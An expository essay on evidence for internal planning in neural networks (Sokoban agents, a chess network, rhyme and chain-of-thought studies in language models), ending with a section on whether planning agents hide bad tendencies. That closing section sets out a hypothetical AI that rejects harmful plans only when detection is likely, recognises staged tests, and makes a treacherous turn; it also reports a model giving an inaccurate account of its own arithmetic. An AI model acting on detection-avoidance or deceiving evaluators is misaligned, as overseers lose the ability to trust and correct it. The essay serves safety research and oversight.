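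In a further test, the trained agent had to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while its network kept running. It solved about 5 per cent more medium-difficulty levels than it did without the wait. A simpler network with a memory did not improve with waiting.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour: a planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra thinking time. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. The definition of an internal trial excludes such a network if it only reproduces answers it has stored from the planner. Better performance with extra thinking time is evidence against stored answers, because a looked-up answer stays the same however long the agent waits. But the improvement doesn't show how the network uses the time.

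### Reading the agent's plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined an agent of the same design using *probes*, which are small classifiers trained to read information out of a network's internal activity. For every square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and, if so, moving in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square.

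A probe can mislead if it computes the answer itself instead of reading it from the agent's memory. To check for this, Bush and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on the board alone. They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of a category and raises few false alarms. A perfect probe scores 1. The table averages this score over the four directions and "never", using the middle of the network's three layers.

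| Prediction | Memory, one square | Board, one square | Memory, 3×3 squares | Board, 3×3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Next box push off the square | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The agent's memory therefore contains information about future moves that a simple probe can't get from the nearby part of the board. But probes trained to predict the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead did only slightly better on the memory than on the board. The plan evidently resembles a set of directions tied to locations on the board more than a list of moves in order.

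Bush and colleagues drew these arrows after successive updates and watched the routes form. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, until they met. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent from reaching another box and its target. A few updates later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor.

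These examples come from levels designed to make plans easy to see, but average results from ordinary levels are consistent with them. When the agent had to wait for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 ordinary levels, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate.

### Changing the plan

A probe shows that information is present, but the network might not use it. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the agent's memory. For each answer, such as "a box will move right", a trained probe provides a pattern of numbers that can be added to the memory of a square. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, marked the short route as "never", and added an arrow at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in per cent, with random patterns as a control:

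| Edited route | Pattern | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's | From trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's | Random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random patterns worked surprisingly often in some layers, though their success varied greatly between patterns. Disturbing the memory can evidently be enough to stop the agent from taking the short route. The trained patterns still did much better, and in the published examples the arrows formed a new route that extended beyond the edited squares. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, so the test was less varied than the number of levels suggests.

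Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar edits on standard difficult levels. Edits to a box's direction had the intended effect 49.3 per cent of the time, and seemed to fail mainly when the new push would trap a box. Counting an edit as successful if it worked for any of the three alternative directions raised the figure to 82.5 per cent. The network may have been rejecting bad pushes, but Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that they edited only one square, so the rest of the memory still contained the old plan.

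They also found a likely reason why waiting helps. The agent often walks in a circle at the start of a level, even though every step reduces its reward. Its plans were worse than usual when it began a circle, and they improved faster than usual while it walked. When the researchers made it stand still instead, it then followed the same path as it had after circling for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. The circles seem to give the network time to improve its plan before a push that can't be undone.

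Having a plan is different from comparing several plans. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network stored a value for each plan and chose the highest-valued one. They concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search by comparing plans.

### How routes compete

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, traced the mechanism through the network's weights. The network's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid the size of the board. In a "right" channel for boxes, a high number on a square means that a box there will move right. The researchers identified 59 channels that hold routes. Erasing the information these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing it from only 37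 route channels, chosen at random, still cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

The network builds a route in four steps:

1. Start: it marks possible first steps next to the boxes and possible last steps next to the targets.
2. Extend: learned weights copy each mark to the next square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker weights add turns, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them.
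3. Prune: obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so that another can take its place.
4. Choose: if routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

The weights in the second step encode the rule that a Sokoban box pushed right moves one square to the right. The agent therefore learned part of a world model, although its training never required it to predict the next board.

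Taufeeque and colleagues showed the competition in a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the memory at first, but one was slightly stronger and soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The 2024 paper had found no evidence of plans existing side by side.

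This comes close to meeting all four conditions for an internal trial. The network generates alternative routes before the agent pushes anything, and it extends them according to where each push would take the box. There is also good evidence that the agent's actions depend on these routes, because editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3 per cent of tests.

Evaluation is the weakest part. Activations in the channels spread back from targets to strengthen a route and from obstacles to weaken it, but they don't reflect the penalty for each step. The network usually chooses a short route because it connects the box to the target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They regard the activations as a learned value function that differs, harmlessly in this case, from the reward used in training. The network therefore tests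 routes only roughly, choosing the first to form a strong connection even if another would earn more reward.

### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a tree search, as AlphaZero does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies its policy network without the search. The network chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. It keeps a separate block of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares matter.

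In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information stored at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, although nothing moves to h4 until two moves later. (Each player's turn counts as one move here.)

Jenner and colleagues tested this with *activation patching*:

1. They ran the network on the original board and recorded the probability it gave to the correct move.
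2. They ran it on a "corrupted" board, with a small change that altered the best move.
3. They ran it on the original board again, but replaced the activity at one square in one layer with the activity from the corrupted board.

If the probability of the correct move falls sharply in the last step, the replaced activity contained information that the network needed.

Patching the square of the third move in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the first move's square and the altered one, the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

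They then looked at *attention heads*, the parts of the network that pass information between squares. One head often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Blocking this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles.

Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces, such as rooks. In puzzles where a rook made the third move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from passing on information from the square where the rook would land. They did the same for knights and bishops. These interventions reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. This result is the study's best evidence of prediction, because it suggests the network uses the effects a piece would have from a square it has not yet reached. A probe also identified the third move's square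 with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe of an untrained copy of the network.

### Comparing two lines of play

Showing that a network represents a good future move is weaker evidence of planning than showing that it compares alternative moves. Jenner and colleagues followed only the winning line in each puzzle and acknowledged that they had not tested whether the network compares alternatives.

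Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the third move of one line often raised the probability of the first move of the other, as would be expected if the later part of each line counted in its favour. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one good line, partly because the probability was already divided between two moves. In longer puzzles, Cruz found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though they were weak by then.

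A player who looks ahead has to consider the opponent's replies, but patching the square where a reply landed had little effect unless one of the player's own moves ended there too. Probes could still find information about the replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

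The chess network therefore seems to represent more than one candidate line, and its output depends on the later moves in each. The evidence that it predicts the resulting positions is only partial, and these experiments don't isolate any rating it may give them.

### Correct moves that the output loses

An internal trial can also reach the right answer without determining which move the network plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied the same chess network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026). They used a *logit lens*, which passes an earlier layer's activity directly to the network's output stage, skipping the later layers. This shows which move the network would have chosen at that point.

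In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, all too hard for a weaker network. By the same standard, the network solved 23,601 others. Forgotten puzzles were included only if the network gave each later move in the solution a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played, so it could find the rest of the solution.

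Look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move was again unusually important. Blocking the connection identified by Jenner and colleagues again reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of cases. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in the solved puzzles.

The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues scored each layer's preferred moves with hand-written measures from the chess engine Stockfish, such as king safety, and found that the late layers increasingly favoured safe play.

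To test whether this preference was responsible, they shifted the activity in a late layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles after the change. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

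The preference for safety evidently has a large effect, but the 71.7 per cent figure probably overstates how often it suppressed a solution the network had already found. With the same shift, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward bold moves, so bolder play can help even where the network had not found the answer.

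The network was trained to copy the results of a tree search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it favoured the correct move in 99.4 per cent of them, so the training objective did not cause the errors. Presumably, cautious play worked well in ordinary games and the network carried it over to positions where it was a mistake.

In these puzzles, the network's output depends on look-ahead to varying degrees. In one of them, blocking the look-ahead connection reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, so look-ahead was affecting the output, but not enough to change the move. Finding a planning mechanism in a network is therefore not enough to predict that the network will act on its result.

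### Could learned rules of thumb explain the results?

All these measurements could be accurate even if the chess network doesn't look ahead. During training, it could have learned a huge number of patterns that involve future squares without working out any future position. For example, it might have learned to move a knight when the knight can give check near the king, a pawn must then capture it, and a rook can reach the file that the capture opens.

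To apply this pattern, the network has to check the rook's square. Patching that square or blocking its connection to the knight's square would therefore spoil the answer, and a probe could learn to find the rook's square. Two such patterns could compete in the puzzles with two good lines, and a general preference for safety could outweigh the correct pattern in the forgotten puzzles. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

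Each study still rules out some versions of this explanation:

| Study | What it counts against | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues | A stored answer for each position | A simple rule applied again and again |
| Bush and colleagues | Plans that appear in the memory but have no effect | A plan built without comparing outcomes |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) | A large collection of unrelated patterns | A crude choice, such as taking the first route to connect |
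| Jenner and colleagues | Patterns simple enough for a weaker network | Complex patterns that include future squares |
| Cruz | Attention to only one line of play | Competition between complex patterns |
| Sandmann and colleagues | Treating a wrong move as proof that look-ahead failed | Middle layers that are sometimes right for shallow reasons |

A middle layer could pick the right move just because it gives check or captures a piece. About 77 per cent of the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles give check and 78 per cent capture a piece, and in a worked example the earlier layers favoured captures and then checks. Sandmann and colleagues blocked the look-ahead connection in forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the second-to-last layer still ranked the correct move first. The move lost first place in 29.9 per cent of them. In the rest, other connections may have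 carried the same information, or a simple pattern may have been enough.

The case for planning is stronger in Sokoban because researchers can tell from the network's weights which rules it uses to extend a route. It uses the same rules everywhere on the board. Although it trained only on 10×10 levels, it solved a 40×40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that encode these rules by 1.4.

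Bush and colleagues also put abnormal obstacles in the agent's way, as Dennett recommended doing with beavers. When they added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the arrows changed to a route around it. When they removed the agent from the board, the arrows still linked boxes to targets. Memorised patterns would be unlikely to cover such cases.

The extension rules compute where a push would take a box, and the agent's move changes with the result, so the process isn't a reflex even if the rules are called heuristics. Nobody has yet described the chess network's look-ahead in comparable detail. Cruz suggests testing such networks on chess with slightly different rules. Patterns learned from ordinary chess should often fail there, but look-ahead might fail too if it relies on what the network has learned about how the pieces move.

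## Whether a language model's answer depends on its trials

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network's layers, as each move does in the chess network. The model could run an internal trial within these passes, where no reader would see it, or write the trial out in its chain of thought.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Rhyming verse is a convenient test of hidden planning. A model could write whatever comes next and look for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

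Lindsey and colleagues broke the model's activity down into *features*, patterns that each tend to stand for one concept, such as a word or a sound. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

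In another test, the researchers suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" taken from a different poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

The end of the line therefore depends on something the model represents before it starts writing the line. Whether this is an internal trial is less clear, because the model had two candidate words but the experiments don't show it predicting how each line would turn out and comparing the results. It may simply have used the word that was more strongly active, much as the Sokoban network follows the stronger route. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so either their method missed such features in the other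 poems or the model doesn't always plan.

### Telling planning from improvising

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, proposed two criteria for planning. A feature has to meet both:

1. Future-token encoding: when read with a logit lens, the feature points to a word that the model will write later.
2. Precursor influence: suppressing the feature early changes the next word and at least one word after that, and the later word never appears.

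If a feature points to a word but affects the output only just before that word, the model is improvising.

Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria. The features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word, so the model found a good rhyme without planning it.

Nainani and colleagues then examined 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They found that it planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and they gave the other 36 neither label. In one of the planned tasks, the program had to calculate *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. A feature for the "2" in *n* + 2 was already active when the model was about to write the first bracket. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a different kind of program, which failed its tests.

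An earlier version of the model, not trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the formula task, it was planning towards a minus sign as well as the "2", and its formula was wrong. Suppressing the minus sign led it to the correct formula. A model can thus write towards a plan without having checked that the plan is good.

### Larger models and other families

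In 2026, several groups tested whether other models plan their rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, began with an easier task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". In the Qwen3 family, the two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. It did worse on those cases when Hanna and Ameisen switched off its features for the coming noun.

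Smaller models sometimes represented the coming word but did not choose earlier words to fit it. In a similar test with numbers, they could calculate that one dog was left but wrote "there are 1 dog".

Rhymes need more foresight. The table shows what happened when researchers changed a model's activity at or near the end of the first line, to make the second line end with a different sound or word:

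| Study | Model | Place of the change | Lines with the new ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | 70% |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Larger Qwen3 models, up to 14 billion parameters | End of the first line | About 40% |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B | Line break | 63% |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Line break | Near zero |
| Jacopin | Small models, up to 2.6 billion parameters | Line break | Under 1% |

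The Qwen3 result is stronger than it looks, because those models rhymed only about 60 per cent of the time without interference. But the words before the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that the models often carry a rhyme forward but seldom choose the preceding words to fit it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each of three families, but replacing the activity there redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The large Qwen3 and Llama models evidently get the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they produce the rhyming word. They don't use the information at the line break, so a probe alone would have been misleading.

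In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Claude result extends, not as a refutation.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) nevertheless call planning universal in *What's the plan?*, based on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They mostly changed the models' activity at the last word of the first line, which could redirect the rhyme in every model. This is rather like changing the word itself, which would also change the rhyme in a model that improvises.

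Their better evidence comes from the words leading up to the rhyme. When they redirected the rhyme, one model changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had models fill in the missing word. The models chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line must have prepared for it to some extent.

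That suggests that even small models plan a little, though much less than Claude did in the rabbit example. Hanna and Ameisen offer a possible reason. In ordinary training, the text supplies the right "an" even when the model failed to predict it, so poor planning is barely penalized. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own writing has to continue from the words it has already written. If this is right, reasoning models may plan further ahead than most of those in the table.

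### Interfering with the written working

Trials in a chain of thought are easier to see, but the answer may not depend on them. Suppose a model is again factoring 8,051, and rejects 87 × 93 (which gives 8,091) before finding 83 × 97. Researchers can interfere with this text in four ways:

1. Cut it short: they stop the model after it rejects 87 × 93 and demand an answer. If it gives 83 × 97 anyway, it didn't need to write the rest.
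2. Insert an error: they change 8,091 to 8,051. A model that relies on its text may now accept 87 × 93.
3. Resample a step: they delete one step, let the model write many new versions of it, and continue from each. If the answers vary with what the new step says, the step matters.
4. Substitute filler: they replace the working with a row of dots of the same length. If accuracy falls, the content of the working mattered, and not just the extra computing time.

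Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. *MamaReason* (2026) describes their test of cutting the reasoning short, and *AhaPro* (2026) builds on such work with a more controlled version. *AhaPro* starts at the point where a model meets a conflict in its reasoning, and varies whether the earlier reasoning stays and whether an independent search for candidates supports the reasoning that follows. This helps separate the effect of reconsidering from the effect of having new options.

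A changed answer is fairly good evidence that the model depends on its written trials, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous. A model that still answers 83 × 97 after the inserted error may not have used the text, or it may have used it and detected the error. The text it writes after the error can help distinguish these cases. The difficulty of the problem also matters, because a model that can factor 8,051 without written working may still need it for a larger number.

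### What "wait" marks

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, used inserted errors to find out what prompts a model to write "wait". They gave OLMo-3, a model whose training stages are public, the beginnings of solutions, each in a correct version and a version with one arithmetic error. Then they counted how often "wait" appeared in the next two sentences:

| Stage of OLMo-3 | After an error | After correct steps |
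|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The model clearly writes "wait" at least partly in response to errors, but it also often writes it when there is no error. If one passage in twenty contained an error, only about 13 per cent of the trained model's "waits" would follow one. The experiment also doesn't show how often the model then fixed the error.

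Models can learn to solve problems without writing "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning on models that hardly ever wrote the word at the start. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of the 18 cases the models still hardly ever wrote "wait". Other phrases for reconsidering, such as "let me check", did not take its place. When the researchers traced where "wait" came from, the source in most models was earlier training data. These results make the sudden rise of "wait" in DeepSeek's R1-Zero weaker evidence that the model had discovered how to check its work.

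*Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the answer through the chain of thought and looks for the point where it jumps. A "wait" is likely to change the answer only if it comes before the jump, where it usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning. After the jump, it generally double-checks or restates a solution the model has already reached.

What a model does after writing "wait" depends partly on its internal state before the word. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found features just before "wait" that, when changed, could lead the model to start again, recall a fact, express doubt or double-check.

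Other research that Kou and colleagues cite has mixed results. Reflections after a first answer mostly confirm it, many written steps have little effect on the answer, and suppressing words like "wait" reduces trained models' accuracy only slightly. Yet the text tends to change course where probes detect a shift in the model's beliefs, which would be surprising if the text had nothing to do with how the model reaches its answer.

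### Apparent moments of insight

A model that changes its approach halfway through a problem may look as if it has had a sudden insight. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million chains of thought for such changes and found them in 6.31 per cent. On mathematics problems, attempts with a change were less accurate:

| Model | No change of approach | Change of approach |
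|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Changing course may account for only part of this gap, since models probably change course more often on problems they find hard. Comparing attempts at the same problem cut the gap for the smallest model from 18 points to about 8. Bad starts may explain some of the remaining gap, because they give a model more reason to try something else.

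D'Aliberti and Ribeiro also prompted the smallest model to reconsider and answer again. Its accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent, with 50,574 wrong answers becoming right and 23,500 right answers becoming wrong. These were about 23 per cent of each group, so accuracy rose only because more of the first answers were wrong than right. Some answers would have changed on a second attempt even without the prompt.

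These models were small, and GPT-4o identified their changes of approach. Its judgements agreed well with those of human judges in a check, but language models can get this kind of judgement wrong. When Kou and colleagues had two language models label revisions in OLMo-3's working, one model's labels showed revisions becoming rarer with training, while human experts found that they became more common.

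### Working or report

There is good reason to think that a language model's answers to hard problems depend on its written trials. A network has a fixed number of layers, and in an ordinary language model only the written tokens carry a result from the last layer back to the first. If a calculation has more steps than the layers can perform, and each step uses the result of the one before, as in a long division, the model has to write out intermediate results and can't work out the answer beforehand.

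Many questions need far fewer steps, and a model's account of how it answered them can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced how it reached 95. One part of the network estimated that the sum was near 92, another worked out that it ended in 5, and the model combined the two. When they asked how it had done this, it instead described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

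Claude gave this explanation after its answer, so the answer can't have depended on it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, but the model may still have chosen the answer before writing it. Maar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. They see this as another case of planning, in which the model writes its reasoning to reach a particular answer, much as Claude wrote its line to end with "rabbit".

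Both accounts can be true of a single chain of thought. A model might need to write out steps to calculate 83 × 97, and then write three more paragraphs of checking that would be very unlikely to change the answer. A jump in the probability of the answer roughly marks where the model stops depending on what it writes.

### Reasoning without words

Language models do some reasoning without writing it out. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers "Austin" without writing "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas were active before the model answered. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer therefore depends on an unwritten intermediate step, though this is a single inference and not a comparison of options.

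Designers can also let a model do longer hidden reasoning. The model feeds its last layer's activity back in as its next input instead of turning it into a word, and it may do this many times before it writes anything. The number of layers then no longer limits the reasoning, so the model could in principle propose, test and reject a candidate without leaving any text. Researchers could still cut short or disturb such reasoning, but they would need a decoder to learn what it was about.

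Even in ordinary models, decoders recover only a rough outline of what is coming. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *PARASCOPES*, took the activity of a small Llama model at the break between two paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from it. The table shows how similar several reconstructions were to the real paragraph, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

| Source of the reconstruction | Similarity |
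|---|---|
| No information about the text | 0.20 |
| Activity, placed in a copy of the model with no other context | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activity, translated by a trained decoder | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

The activity was therefore about as informative as the first five tokens. The trained decoder usually got the general subject right but recovered moderately detailed content in only 3 per cent of cases.

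Pochinkov and colleagues also examined when the next paragraph's topic appeared in a second model, Gemma-2-9B. Text decoded from just before the paragraph break had a similarity of only 0.12 to the coming paragraph, compared with 0.48 for text decoded at the break itself. The model seemed to hold little information about the next paragraph until it was about to write it.

Decoding an upcoming topic from a model's activity is also easier than detecting a trial. A model that had tested two options would have activity for both the one it rejected and the one it kept, but a decoder trained to predict the finished text would not be trained to detect the rejected one.

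## Whether failing in simulation leaves fewer warning signs

The plans an agent rejects can reveal more about it than the plan it carries out. Suppose the delivery robot has orders never to cut through a laboratory, where it could knock over glassware, but the shortcut would save time. A robot that learns only by acting drives through, breaks a flask and loses reward, and its owners find out what it is inclined to do. A second robot rejects the shortcut because it predicts that a camera would record it, and a third because it predicts that glass would break. Both take the corridor, so their owners can't tell from the route which robot was avoiding the camera and which was avoiding the damage.

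This is the basis of an argument that agents which test plans internally give less warning of bad tendencies:

1. An agent that learns by acting makes its mistakes in the world, where people may see them.
2. An agent that runs internal trials drops many bad plans before acting, so nobody sees those mistakes.
3. Such an agent may rate a harmful plan as bad only because people would detect it.
4. If people do catch this agent, it failed to predict that they would. What they see therefore reflects the errors in its world model, not how often it considers harmful plans.
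5. As its world model improves, people will catch it less often, even if its tendencies stay the same.

The second premise also describes a benefit, since safe-exploration methods aim to reduce accidents during learning. The third premise is the most open to dispute. The evaluation in an internal trial can use any criterion, including harm, detection or the length of the route.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

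Suppose an agent considers 1,000 harmful plans, and people would detect every one that it carried out. If testing them in its world model removes 99 per cent, people see ten failures. If a better world model removes 99.9 per cent, people see only one, even though the agent still considers 1,000 harmful plans.

A test that rejects plans because they are harmful can produce the same record. The two kinds of agent differ only when the agent believes that nobody can detect what it does:

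| Why the agent rejects plans | Share removed in ordinary use | Failures in ordinary use | Failures when it expects no detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no inner test | 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People would detect them | 99% | 10 | 1,000 |
| The same, with a better model | 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 |
| They would do harm | 99% | 10 | 10 |

The first row is exaggerated, because an agent without an inner test would learn from its early punishments and stop long before the thousandth failure. Those early failures would still serve as a warning.

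Someone who thought the second and fourth agents equally likely beforehand should still think so after seeing ten failures. To tell them apart, an evaluator could stage a situation in which detection looks impossible and record what happens. This works only if the agent doesn't recognise the staging. If it recognises a share *q* of staged situations and behaves there as it does in ordinary use, the detection-avoiding agent fails

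10*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*)

times. That comes to 109 failures if it recognises 90 per cent of the tests, which is easy to distinguish from ten. If it recognises 99.9 per cent, it fails 11 times, and the evaluator learns almost nothing.

### Bostrom's turn and Goertzel's stumble

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He warned against judging an AI safe because it behaves well while people confine and study it. A system with bad aims would also have reason to behave well, since people would otherwise correct it or shut it down. It would act on its aims only once it was too strong for people to stop. Bostrom called this change the *treacherous turn*.

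A simple rule shows how the turn could come without any change in the system's aims. Suppose an agent carries out a plan when

*g* > *p* × *c*,

where *g* is what it gains from the plan, *p* is the chance of detection and *c* is what detection would cost it. If *g* is 1 and *c* is 20, it rejects every plan with a 5 per cent or greater chance of detection. If it becomes so powerful that detection costs it only 0.5, it will act even when detection is certain.

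Bostrom also expected people to conclude, wrongly, that smarter systems are safer, after seeing self-driving vehicles and other machines have fewer accidents as they became more intelligent. Someone who saw the failures in the table above fall from ten to one would draw the same conclusion.

Ben Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher, responded to the book in an essay also called *Superintelligence*. The reply associated with him is the "sordid stumble", the idea that a system without good values would reveal this before it could deceive people. Deception is difficult because the system has to know what people want to see and what they can observe, and then keep up the pretence. A system still learning these things might hide only a fifth of its harmful plans, so people would see 800 of the 1,000.

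The two positions differ mainly over how long this clumsy period would last and how obvious the failures would be. Much also depends on how people respond to the failures. If designers penalise every failure they notice and change nothing else, the penalties also teach the system which failures designers notice.

A system might also become harmful without any earlier failure or deception. If it was trained to earn reward by pleasing people, it could go on pleasing them for as long as that was the best way to earn it. Until it found a way to get the reward without pleasing people, it would have nothing to hide and no harmful plans to reject, so even a complete record of its internal trials would give no warning.

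The table supports treating good behaviour as weak evidence about an agent's reasons if the agent expected people to detect bad behaviour, and as stronger evidence if the agent believed nobody was watching. This claim is narrow enough to avoid one objection to Bostrom's argument, which is that it seems to make good behaviour worthless as evidence, even though people learn whom to trust largely from how others behave. Taken that far, the argument would count against any agent, including a perfectly safe one. Evidence about how the agent reached its decision could also count.

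### Reading the rejected plans

Internal trials may leave a record of such evidence. If overseers can read it, they could learn about many of the 990 plans the agent rejected, as well as the ten it carried out. A reflexive agent produces no such record when it acts.

How much the record reveals depends on the world model. MuZero's search tree lists the actions it considered, but a low value for the laboratory route wouldn't show whether the glass or the camera lowered it. Dreamer can turn its imagined steps back into pictures, so an overseer could watch the imagined robot enter the laboratory and see whether a flask breaks. WebDreamer writes its predictions in ordinary language, and a reasoning model may also write down why it is dropping a plan.

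Nobody could read all this text, so developers use other models to monitor it. Suppose a monitor flags 30 per cent of the 990 rejected plans. Those 297 flags provide far more warning than ten visible failures. But if the agent also considers a million harmless plans and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will raise 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than a quarter of its flags will be correct.

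In July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and some forty other researchers, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should preserve the chain of thought as a source of evidence. They gave two reasons to expect it to reveal bad intentions. A model needs the text as working memory on hard tasks, and it may write out its reasoning on easier ones even when it doesn't have to. A complicated plan to deceive people would probably need that working memory, whereas a simple habit of avoiding notice might leave no text.

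They also called the opportunity fragile. Further reinforcement learning might make the text less readable, and new designs might let models reason without words. Training that rewards or penalises the chain of thought itself might teach a model to write what its graders want to see. They recommended that developers measure how easy their models are to monitor and consider the results when deciding how to train and release them.

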